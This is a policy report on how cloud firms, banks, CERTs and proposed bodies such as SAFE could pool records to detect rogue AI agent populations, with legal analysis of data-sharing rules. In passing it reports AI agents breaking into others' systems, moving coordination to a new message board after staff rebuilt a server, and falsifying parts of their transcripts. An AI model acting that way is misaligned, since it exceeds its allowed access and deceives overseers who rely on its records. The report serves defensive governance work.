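Half the participants left in 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. It fell by more than nine-tenths in 2022, when a net 15 more left, because the agency that stopped sharing had been supplying about 9 million items. The recovery in 2024 came from a single company, a cybersecurity platform that passes on its customers' data. It added more than 4 million items each to the collection for federal agencies and the public one, making up 83% and 89% of their totals. If many of these were the same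 items, the headline figure includes them twice.

Neither column measures how well AIS worked. A million stale addresses can be less useful than one accurate description of an intruder's method. And when one company supplies nearly all the data, the other participants inherit its blind spots, so a rogue population that avoided that company's customers would hardly appear.

Better evidence is scarce. For the latest review, the inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their opinions, but only 10 answered, all private organisations. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The service cost about $1 million a month. CISA said it had no near-term plan to close the service and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

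An earlier joint review by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies was milder. Mondaq summarises it as finding that sharing was adequate but barriers remained. The reviews don't really conflict, because an agency can meet all the law's requirements, which concern procedures, classification and security clearances, while most of its partners leave. DHS's inspector general also found in 2025 that CISA met those requirements.

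### How little threat feeds overlap

Many companies and volunteers publish *threat feeds*, lists of addresses, domains or files that they consider malicious. Researchers have repeatedly found that different feeds have few entries in common, so the feeds can't all cover most of the threats.

Leigh Metcalf and Jonathan Spring of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University compared more than 80 blacklists from 2012 to 2014. More than 96% of the domain names and over 82% of the internet addresses appeared on only one list. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Vector Guo Li and colleagues studied 55 feeds and also found that most overlapped little with the others, even when they were described as covering the same kind of threat.

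Paid threat data is also incomplete. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared indicators from two leading commercial providers, whose customers include governments and large banks. For 22 hacking groups that both providers claimed to track, the overlap averaged between 2.5% and 4%, depending on the type of indicator. When both had an indicator, one tended to have it about a month before the other.

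Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If two feeds each list 1,000 addresses chosen independently from the same pool, and 30 appear in both, the pool contains about 1,000 × 1,000 / 30, or 33,000 addresses. Each feed would cover about 3% of the pool, and the two together about 6%. These numbers are invented, but the overlap is similar to the one Bouwman and colleagues found. The result is only a rough estimate, and it is too high if the providers watch different regions or customers, or if mistaken entries reduce the overlap.

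Low overlap is still a good reason to pool sources, because each new source adds mostly new entries, but it makes it hard to confirm one source with another. In this example, an analyst who ignored every address listed by only one feed would keep 30 and discard 1,940. The entries that appear in more than one feed are not necessarily the most reliable, since one provider may have copied the other. Likewise, a lab and a cloud company may both be right about a population of rogue agents even if they have no account or address in common.

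### Free-riding

Organisations may also share little because they would rather receive information than supply it. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators through AIS, while well over a hundred were signed up to receive them.

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn of the University of Maryland analysed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security. When they share information, each benefits from part of the other's spending and can reach the same level of protection while spending less. Both firms are better off if both share, but each would do better still by receiving the other's information and giving none back.

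A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm with no protection expects to lose $100,000 a year to attacks, and that spending reduces the loss to

expected loss = $100,000 / (1 + *s*)

Here *s* is the firm's own security spending in thousands of dollars, plus half of the other firm's spending if the other firm shares. Each extra $1,000 of protection is worth buying until *s* reaches 9, when the expected loss is $10,000. Sharing also costs a firm $1,000 a year in legal checks and staff time. The firms first decide whether to share and then how much to spend.

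| Choice | Firm A's total cost | Firm B's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Both share | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Only A shares | $20,000 | $14,500 |

When neither firm shares information, each spends $9,000 and expects to lose $10,000. When both share, each spends only $6,000 because it also benefits from half of the other's $6,000. When only firm A shares, A still spends $9,000, but firm B benefits from half of that and spends only $4,500. Each firm saves money by not sharing, whatever the other does, so each pays $19,000 instead of $17,000.

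In this version, sharing makes protection cheaper but not stronger. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn show more generally that sharing can raise or lower security, depending on how spending and shared information affect the chance of a breach. They conclude that sharing arrangements need incentives, such as payments or rules, to bring the benefits their supporters expect.

The model leaves out much of what happens in practice. Firms meet repeatedly, and a member that never contributes may lose the others' trust, especially in a small group where people know each other. Anonymous reporting makes sharing less risky, but it hides who has contributed nothing. The figures for AIS are consistent with free-riding but don't prove it, because a firm might also stay silent when it has little worth sending or worries that its lawyers will object.

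The incentive to share information about rogue agents could be weaker than in the model. A cloud company that reports an odd customer risks losing one who turns out to be lawful, and it may get nothing in return. The benefit goes to the hospitals, banks and rival hosts that the agents would otherwise have used next.

### The Conficker Working Group

The coalition against the Conficker worm is a better precedent for rogue agents than any routine exchange of indicators, because it faced software that spread by itself and had operators nobody could find. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. It infected several million computers whose owners had not installed the update. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords.

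Each day, computers infected by the worm used the date to calculate a new list of 250 domain names, the same on every machine, and tried to contact them for instructions. The operators could send instructions by registering any one of those names. Researchers who took the worm apart could calculate the lists weeks ahead. Some began registering the names before the operators did, and one of them, Rick Wesson, paid for many himself.

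That soon became too much for individuals. By February 2009 the researchers had joined with Microsoft, other security companies, domain registry operators, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide. Members pooled their analysis of the worm's code, their power to register or block domain names, and records from *sinkholes*. A sinkhole is a server that answers at a domain name the defenders control and logs every machine that contacts it. Because infected computers contacted the sinkholes themselves, the group could see infections in networks whose owners had reported nothing.

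In March the operators released a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The group had about four weeks to get help from the registries, many of which had never dealt with such a request. Each infected computer would try only 500 of the day's names, chosen at random, so the operators could have reached about 1% of the machines that day through a single name that the defenders missed.

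The group mostly succeeded, and the operators never used the domains to take command of the full botnet. But the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other, and in April the operators used this channel to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. Blocking the domains had bought time and limited the damage, but the operators could still reach the machines that were able to exchange updates.

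*Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned*, a study commissioned by DHS, draws mainly on interviews with participants. Most thought the group had kept the botnet's author from controlling it, and that its largest failure was leaving so many infected computers uncleaned. Several complained that government agencies took information from the group and gave little back. The participants had reason to think well of their own work, but the sinkhole records support both the success and the failure.

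Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten used those records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). Six years after the group took over the domains, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the operators had abandoned the botnet. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect on how fast infections disappeared. Infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced Windows XP. Some internet providers may have judged that a neutralised worm wasn't worth the cost of contacting customers.

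Cleaning up AI agents on home routers and television boxes would be much like cleaning up Conficker. It would also depend on device owners and internet providers, and an accurate list of infected addresses would not make them act. Conficker is a weaker guide to detecting agents. It ran the same fixed code everywhere, so researchers who understood one copy could predict where every copy would try to connect. Agents can agree on a new meeting place, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up a second message board on the server that OpenAI staff had just rebuilt. A coalition might still find a shared resource that the agents can't easily replace, such as a model provider or a store of files, and ask the company that runs it to cut them off.

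### Which features went with useful results

The clearest success in this record came from a group with a narrow question and members who could act on the answer. The Conficker group's analysts knew which domain names to look for each day, and the registries could block them. The Lantern cases in which one company's signal led another to a seller's accounts were similar. Fusion centers had a far broader question, and their quotas rewarded officers for sending reports whether or not anyone needed them.

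Context and feedback probably matter too. AIS participants wanted more than bare addresses, and one call to the contractor would have prevented the Illinois mistake. Unlike most shared data, sinkhole records let defenders see the next day whether their action had worked.

This comparison covers only a few cases, which people studied because they were large, controversial or successful. Small coalitions that achieved nothing seldom publish their lessons, and Conficker's predictable domain lists helped its opponents in a way that another worm might not have. The evidence can't show whether a government office or a member body is the better design, because the two handled different problems and nobody measured what would have happened without them. Automation makes sharing fast, but there is no good evidence on whether it helps overall. No public study has counted how many attacks AIS prevented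 or how many lawful users it blocked by mistake.

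## Bodies built or proposed to pool reports about AI agents

Between January 2025 and December 2026, government agencies, AI companies and researchers set up or proposed at least half a dozen arrangements for sharing reports about AI systems. Most of the organisers wanted companies to learn from each other's mistakes and fix the same weaknesses in their own systems. Sharing those lessons requires a finished investigation and can wait for weeks, but live detection requires someone to compare unexplained records from several institutions while the agents are still running.

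Suppose that, in the invented case, the cloud company flags the GPU rental because the bill is unusually large for a new customer, the payment firm flags the prepaid card, and the hospital sends its login records to the national CERT. A body that pools reports would pass the test if all three reached the same analyst before anyone knew that an AI agent was involved. The timing matters because a lab that knows its agents are responsible can call the victim itself, as OpenAI did on 20 July.

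### The CISA playbook, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI-ISAC

In January 2025, CISA, which runs Automated Indicator Sharing, published its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how AI developers and firms that use AI can voluntarily tell CISA about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It includes checklists of useful details, such as how staff noticed an incident and which indicators they found. CISA analyses the reports and can warn other companies, but each company has to protect its own systems.

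The playbook mainly treats AI systems as targets rather than intruders. An American hospital's report would reach CISA anyway, because CISA acts as the national CERT. A cloud company puzzled by a customer's bill would have no reason to consult the playbook, let alone report the customer. The playbook is still voluntary guidance, and there is no public count of the reports companies have made under it.

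The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. Each member's staff decide how to act on the information, for example by closing an account or adding a filter. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members use them.

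This small group could in principle do more than its agreement requires, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the three largest cloud platforms. Someone who saw both the labs' abuse complaints and the clouds' billing records would have half of the evidence in the invented case. But the agreement covers risks from frontier models, and a large bill doesn't count as one until someone links it to a model. The Forum also doesn't include banks or mid-sized cloud companies.

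The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Banks, hospitals and technology companies could therefore belong to the same center, which the existing ISACs don't offer.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend a narrower AI-ISAC, in which frontier AI developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. They worry mostly about secret tampering, such as a foreign intelligence service poisoning a model's training data so that it writes insecure code for American users. Analysts at this center would learn a lot about espionage but would probably never see a payment firm's alert. They were still asking the department to establish an AI-ISAC in 2026, and by December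 there was no public sign that one had opened.

The White House is launching a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the president's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways to let infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The discussions had not produced a reporting system.

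CISA is not on the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA's absence also hinders live detection, because an American hospital would report an intrusion to CISA.

### What members of SAFE would report

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most detailed scheme written specifically for incidents involving AI agents. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched days after the Hugging Face attack became public. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the first draft on 4 August and invited comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft.

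Participants would include AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Banks and hospitals could therefore join alongside cloud companies.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation;
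- breached confidential information; or
- continued to probe a live system after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

Members would have to report incidents regardless of intent. Under the draft, "believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but it would not excuse a member from reporting it. This requirement would cover Anthropic's three accidental break-ins.

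Members would also report certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects these to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. He adds that the usual system for reporting software flaws fits agents badly, because when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no flaw to assign an identifier to or patch.

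OpenAI's alert of 27 June, after which staff let the run continue, looks like the kind of near miss Krell means. Enough such reports would also help analysts estimate the missing likelihood ratios, though the reports would cover only agents with owners.

### The flight recorder

After an incident, members would preserve the agent's prompts, the traces of its actions, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. In an interview with Axios, Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano compared this to an aircraft's flight recorder, with the *harness* as the recorder because it can log everything the agent does. The harness is the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools.

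*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a security report about an AI agent should contain. An agent's failure can develop over many steps, whereas an ordinary AI failure may come down to one input and one output. The paper therefore suggests recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it passed to other agents, and how the agents communicated. It found no existing standard for such reports. It also warns that machines running in parallel may have inconsistent clocks, which makes it harder to put events in order, and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

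Pustozerova and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that others have attacked. They think their description of the agent could also be used when the agent is the intruder, and cite the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as examples. Those cases also suggest a limit to Boitano's comparison, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, while pilots can't normally alter the flight recorder during a flight.

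A rogue population of agents would control the machines the recorder was on, so SAFE's list of evidence would be useful mainly if investigators seized a machine before the agents wiped it.

### An aviation model without the legal protection

SAFE's designers took inspiration from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others in American aviation can report problems and their own mistakes. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a newsletter article, explains why people use it. Reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA removes the reporter's identity before others see the report and sends back proof of filing. The FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. People have filed more than a million reports under these rules.

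Aviation keeps this system separate from crash investigation, which uses flight recorders. People who report to NASA get no protection for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. SAFE would combine the two roles by receiving members' reports of embarrassing near misses and also examining serious break-ins. A company might be less willing to admit a near miss to an exchange that also investigates break-ins and can recommend that the company publish an account.

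SAFE also has no formal safe harbor to legally protect those who report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of exchanging threat intelligence. But that intelligence usually describes an attack by someone else, whereas a SAFE report might describe how the member's own agent broke into a stranger's computer. Voluntary indicator sharing also has a poor record, which is another reason to doubt that members will report.

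Anonymity would protect a lab less than it protects a pilot, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs. If a report said that an unreleased model had broken into a model-sharing site, readers could identify the company almost at once. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", with no power over SAFE's findings. It is unclear whether they would see confidential reports. If they did, a member would be disclosing a possible offence to officials who might later investigate it.

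Critics also disagree with the organisers about SAFE's independence. TinyFish objects that reports would go to the alliance and not to an outside body like NASA. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. It took over the alliance from Nvidia in September, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). That move helps SAFE's independence, but Nvidia still has a large stake in the outcome because it helped write the draft and is buying Hugging Face, whose staff also contributed.

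### SAFE's missing members and missing reports

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not belong to the alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, responded to doubts in October by citing the number of participants and the "hundreds and hundreds" of companies awaiting approval. He acknowledged that some firms would ask whether sharing with rivals was good for business.

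Which organizations join SAFE matters more than how many. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents in the most serious incidents of 2026, and only those two labs had the transcripts. Unless they join, SAFE would have to learn of similar cases from the victims or the press.

SAFE was not operating in December 2026. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, its website since moving to the Linux Foundation, still presented SAFE as a current request for comments. The organisers had announced no launch date, and as far as public reporting shows, the exchange had not received any reports. Meanwhile, on 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of model-testing tools that it developed with Microsoft and other alliance partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

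Even a fully working SAFE would miss the invented case at the start. Each of its triggers requires somebody to know already that an AI system was involved, and the first confidential report could arrive up to four business days later. SAFE might still help live detection indirectly, because its analysts could turn past incidents into detection rules that a cloud company or CERT could run on its own records.

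### The August letter and neighbouring groups

In August 2026 more than 100 organisations warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the chipmaker AMD and the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet (Grant, 2026, *Tech Giants Call for Cybersecurity Consortium to Deal with AI Threats*). They urged companies and public bodies to pool resources for new defences, and governments to act at every level. The letter was an appeal, so it created no duty to report and no office to receive reports.

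It is easy to confuse with an earlier letter, which OpenAI and Google also signed, asking the White House to support open-source AI. That letter led to the alliance behind SAFE, but neither company joined it. The labs are evidently willing to endorse cooperation in general, but they have been slower to join an exchange that would require them to describe their own failures.

Some AI labs and cloud companies do cooperate on software flaws. Techzine names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative that coordinates repairs to important open-source software. Such flaws are probably easier to share because they are usually in a third party's code and reveal nothing about a company's customers. Akrites would have no use for the cloud company's bill or the payment firm's alert, which concern customers rather than software flaws.

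The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has suitable members but no stated interest in AI agents. It brings together nearly 50 companies in sectors that include finance, information technology and communications, and on 25 November it added chief executives from six more sectors, including health care. It also exchanges information with ISACs, according to *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, a press release in Business News This Week. Its members discuss shared vulnerabilities and good practice, but the press release doesn't suggest that they compare records about individual customers.

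On 13 October a senior Singaporean minister said that his country and others had directly asked the major AI firms for immediate details of incidents. OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but set no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said some governments wanted a deep analysis and others wanted to know at once.

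His distinction matters for detection because a government that hears immediately can compare a partial report with its own records, instead of learning from a deep analysis later. The report must also reach someone who will read it. OpenAI emailed its September notice about the Medicare portal to a public mailbox.

### Three rival designs

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center that would receive information and connect the US government with frontier AI companies. Her main example is a dispute in June, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of their hacking abilities and restored access 18 days later. She calls the dispute a "pickup game", in which the two sides had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went.

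Hersman expects the next dispute to be about biology. AI companies know what their models can do, but intelligence about who wants to build a weapon is highly classified. A joint center could combine the two kinds of knowledge. Her article, published on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, is about people who misuse models. A center designed for that threat would need different data to find agents that nobody is directing.

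The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, wants the government to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". This would at least make one body responsible for piecing reports together, which nobody was before the attempted bombing of flight 253 in 2009. "Risk information" could include an agent's own behaviour as well as the plans of human attackers. Hersman sees the proposal as part of a wider agreement among American policy institutes that government and the AI industry need better ways to communicate.

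Bollinger and colleagues, working through the organisation Arcadia Impact, propose an international monitor made up of cooperating groups and independent of AI developers and any single country. It would begin with public information, such as conversations that users post and registers of website certificates. National AI safety institutes would link it to companies' private data, and philanthropists could pay for the start. The researchers think steady funding from outside the industry would help more than any other change.

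Trust is a problem for all three. A company that has just seen the government force a rival's models offline may hesitate to send that government early evidence of trouble. Hersman proposes regular contact before the next crisis, which is sensible but slow. An independent monitor could not order a model off the market, so labs might speak to it more freely. But it would have little to offer them in return, and it might publish findings that embarrassed them.

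A federal center would clearly have better access to secrets, because its staff could hold security clearances and compare a lab's logs with intelligence reports. Bollinger and colleagues concede that many of the most revealing traces are private and that public sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Their monitor would depend on agreements, not yet in place, with cloud providers and others.

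The Arcadia design has the advantage of independence. A federal office would answer to an administration with its own plans for the AI industry, and companies abroad would have less reason to cooperate with it. Outside researchers exposed the agents on Tencent's cloud without any government's authority. A monitor with members in several countries could pursue a case like that more easily than a federal office could, but it would still need the cloud company to explain who had launched the agents.

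Speed is harder to predict because nobody has tried any of these designs. One federal office with a clear mandate could act faster than a federation whose members must agree on what to share, though a clear mandate did not help the National Counterterrorism Center in 2009. Arcadia's monitor might notice public traces quickly and then wait weeks for a provider to confirm them.

The Arcadia design comes closest to the invented case, because Bollinger and colleagues include billing anomalies and purchases of computing power among the evidence worth combining with network data. But they recommend putting more of the early investment into looking for lawfully deployed agents that drift beyond their instructions than into looking for a rogue population, since current AI systems can already drift in this way.

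### An expert ranking

There is some evidence that specialists would support this kind of work. In July 2026 RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the field. It draws on structured interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop that refined their views. The participants ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

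With so few participants, a different selection of experts could easily have changed the ranking. The category was also broad, covering threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons, so a high score for it doesn't mean the participants wanted clouds and banks to compare customer records.

The paper discloses several commercial interests. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company sells services that match some of the recommendations, including security testing and audits. Another contributor co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to check for any influence on the results. The disclosure does not link information sharing to Irregular's business, so its ranking is less suspect than that of specifications for security testing, which came second for cost-effectiveness.

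### The three records and the same analyst

The table applies the test to each scheme. The last column assumes that the scheme works as its designers intend.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What triggers a report | Who analyses it and who can act | Status in December 2026 | Would the three records meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook | CISA, AI developers and users, partner governments | An attack on an AI system or a flaw in one | CISA analyses; each company acts on its own systems | Published, voluntary guidance | No, CISA would get only the intrusion report |
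| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Large AI developers | A model flaw, attempted misuse or a dangerous capability | Members' own staff do both | Agreed; exchanges are confidential | No |
| AI-ISAC | Infrastructure companies in the government's plan; labs and security agencies in Banerjee and Aarne's | An AI security threat | The center analyses; members act | Planned, with no sign of an opening | Only under the government's plan, and only if it took unexplained records |
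| SAFE | Developers, clouds, researchers and infrastructure operators, with agencies as observers | An AI incident or near miss | SAFE analyses; members act | Draft open for comment | Not before somebody had identified an agent |
| US fusion center or federal fusion point | Federal agencies and AI companies | Information about AI misuse or risk | The center analyses; agencies and companies act | Proposed | Only if banks, smaller clouds and CERTs also sent records |
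| Arcadia's monitor | Independent monitors, AI safety institutes and willing companies | Traces that the monitors find or providers share | The monitors analyse; companies and governments act | Proposed | Possibly, if providers shared billing and payment data |

The schemes mostly fail because they select reports by cause, accepting those that concern AI. Staff who see a large bill, an unusual payment card or a failed login do not know the cause, so they send the record wherever such records usually go, or to nobody.

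Older exchanges that take reports regardless of cause are a little more useful. The hospital could use Automated Indicator Sharing to circulate the address from its log without knowing what was behind it, and the cloud company might recognise the address as its own. Lantern has already connected accounts at technology and payment firms. But neither was built to receive records that are only unusual, such as the cloud company's bill.

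Sending every odd record to one center would also be impractical because of the false alarms. A more modest arrangement would be for institutions to keep their own records and ask each other narrow questions. The CERT could ask which cloud company owned the address in the hospital's log and whether the company had already flagged the customer. If it had, the company could ask the payment firm whether it had also flagged the card. Each question would involve one customer, and nobody would need to suspect an AI agent to ask it. Someone would still have to decide that forty minutes of failed logins was worth asking about, and none of these schemes assigns that responsibility.

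## What the law lets each institution pass on

A firm that tells a CERT who was using an internet address, or answers a cloud company's question about a card, discloses something about a customer. Legislators wrote the laws on such disclosures with human criminals in mind. Whether those laws allow a disclosure depends on the kind of record, the recipient and the country. The rules vary widely between, for example, a payment firm warning a cloud provider about a customer, an AI lab giving a CERT a user's prompts, and an American cloud company sending account data to a European authority.

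### A payment firm warns a cloud provider

Suppose the payment firm in the invented case is American and wants to tell the cloud company that the prepaid card looks suspicious. The obvious route is section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets financial institutions tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist activity. It protects them from liability both for sharing and for not informing the customer. They must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American financial intelligence unit, and check that the recipient has registered too.

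Banks long hesitated to share information about fraud under Section 314(b). FinCEN tried to reassure them with new guidance in June 2026. Its examples of what banks may share include IP addresses, logins from distant places and multiple accounts with similar identifying details, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. Investigators would need these details to link a rogue population's accounts. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that banks may share in real time and may name people who are not the recipient's customers.

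But the cloud company can't receive any of this under 314(b). According to FinCEN, only institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programs, and associations of them, can take part. A list from the consultancy RSM includes banks, casinos, insurers and credit card operators, but no cloud companies or AI labs. Crypto exchanges generally qualify as money services businesses, but federal rules exempt some payment processors from that category. Amazon and Google own licensed payment businesses that might register. Those subsidiaries could not simply forward a warning to their parents' cloud businesses, though, because recipients may use the information only for purposes such as reporting laundering or deciding whether to keep an account.

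Even between two banks, 314(b) might not apply if the agents earned their money lawfully, for example by doing freelance software work and renting servers with the fees. Money laundering usually involves the proceeds of a crime, and these fees would not be. But McDermott reports that FinCEN reads 314(b) as also covering transactions that further or conceal a fraud, and that a suspicion of fraud is enough. Agents would often give grounds for suspicion, because they would probably need a false or borrowed identity to open an account. Verafin (2026), which sells fraud-detection software, lists computer-intrusion fraud among the offences covered.

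American law also treats sending clean money abroad as laundering if the sender intends to promote certain crimes, including some kinds of hacking. It is unclear whether an agent with no owner could have the necessary intent. The hardest case is therefore a group of agents that work openly through an account somebody willingly lent them, break into nothing and spend the fees they earn on servers. A bank that knew all this would have no clear basis for using 314(b). In practice, it would seldom know where the money came from and might reasonably suspect fraud. Even then, its protection would be uncertain because no court has tested whether 314(b) covers fraud, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*.

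If the payment firm has filed a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, it also must not reveal the report or anything that would show it exists. It can still share the underlying facts, such as the payments and the device used to make them. But a cautious compliance officer may say nothing, for fear that an unprompted warning would hint at a report.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a general financial privacy law, restricts what financial firms tell outsiders about their customers, with an exception for preventing fraud. The payment firm could probably tell the cloud company that a card appeared to be stolen. An odd pattern of small hosting payments might not fit the exception, and the firm would lack 314(b)'s protection if an innocent customer sued.

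### The same warning in Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the payment firm would need a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to share customer data. The most likely basis is a *legitimate interest*, which requires the firm to show that sharing is necessary and that the customer's interests do not outweigh its own. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. The firm must also limit what it sends and how long it keeps the data, and national laws often further restrict data about suspected offences. A weekly file of every customer with unusual hosting payments would therefore be much harder to defend than a warning about one apparently stolen card.

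From July 2027, Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks, crypto firms and other regulated businesses form information-sharing partnerships that public authorities can join. Members will be able to exchange customer details, transactions and suspicions, but mainly about customers who present a higher risk or whose risk they need to establish. They must assess the effect on privacy beforehand and record each exchange. A member that receives a warning must make its own assessment before it acts against the customer. Cloud companies and AI labs are not regulated businesses for this purpose, so the partnerships leave the same gap as 314(b).

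British data protection law resembles the EU's, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made preventing and detecting crime a "recognised" legitimate interest. A firm that relies on it must still show that sharing is necessary but need not weigh the customer's interests each time. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 also protects banks and some other regulated firms, but not cloud providers or AI labs, from claims for breach of confidence when they warn each other about economic crime.

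Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) is more promising. The National Crime Agency (NCA) started it in 2015 and runs it with other law enforcement bodies and more than 40 financial institutions. An investigator brings a live case, with names or accounts, to a regular meeting. Vetted bank staff search their banks' records and report what they find to the investigator, who decides what to pursue. Separate expert groups turn patterns from such cases into alerts for the wider industry. The banks keep their own databases and answer questions about particular suspects, as the cloud company and payment firm would in the invented case.

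The NCA says the taskforce has supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or restraint of £86 million. It also says members identified more than 7,400 suspect accounts. These figures show that banks and police use the arrangement regularly, but not how many cases would have succeeded without it or how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people. The £86 million, a total for several years, is less than 0.1% of the more than £100 billion that the NCA estimates criminals launder through Britain each year. The police also usually start with a suspect, whereas investigators of a rogue population might have only an address and a card.

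JMLIT's legal basis would be easier to extend than 314(b). Under section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, anyone, not only a bank, can give the NCA information that helps it do its job without the person sharing it breaching a duty of confidence, though data protection law still applies. A cloud company or AI lab could therefore join similar meetings. However, the NCA's job is to fight serious and organised crime, and agents with no criminal behind them might fall outside that.

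### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the broadest American legal basis for sharing. Its main provision, codified as *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It therefore overrides conflicting privacy laws, but only for information that meets the Act's definition of a cyber threat indicator and serves a cybersecurity purpose.

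The hospital's login records would probably qualify as cyber threat indicators. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, gives the similar example of a web server log that shows an address testing for an unpatched flaw. The cloud company's large bill would not qualify by itself. Under the guidance, authorised activity such as heavy use of bandwidth is not a cybersecurity threat, and neither is conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. The Act may therefore not cover a warning about agents that open fifty accounts under invented names but do nothing else wrong.

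A company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When sharing a phishing email, for example, it can usually include the sender's address but must usually remove the recipient's name. The payment firm could use the Act to tell the cloud company about a card that paid for servers attacking hospitals, if the card details were necessary to describe or identify the attack. Its legal case for sharing them would be much weaker before anyone had connected the card with an attack.

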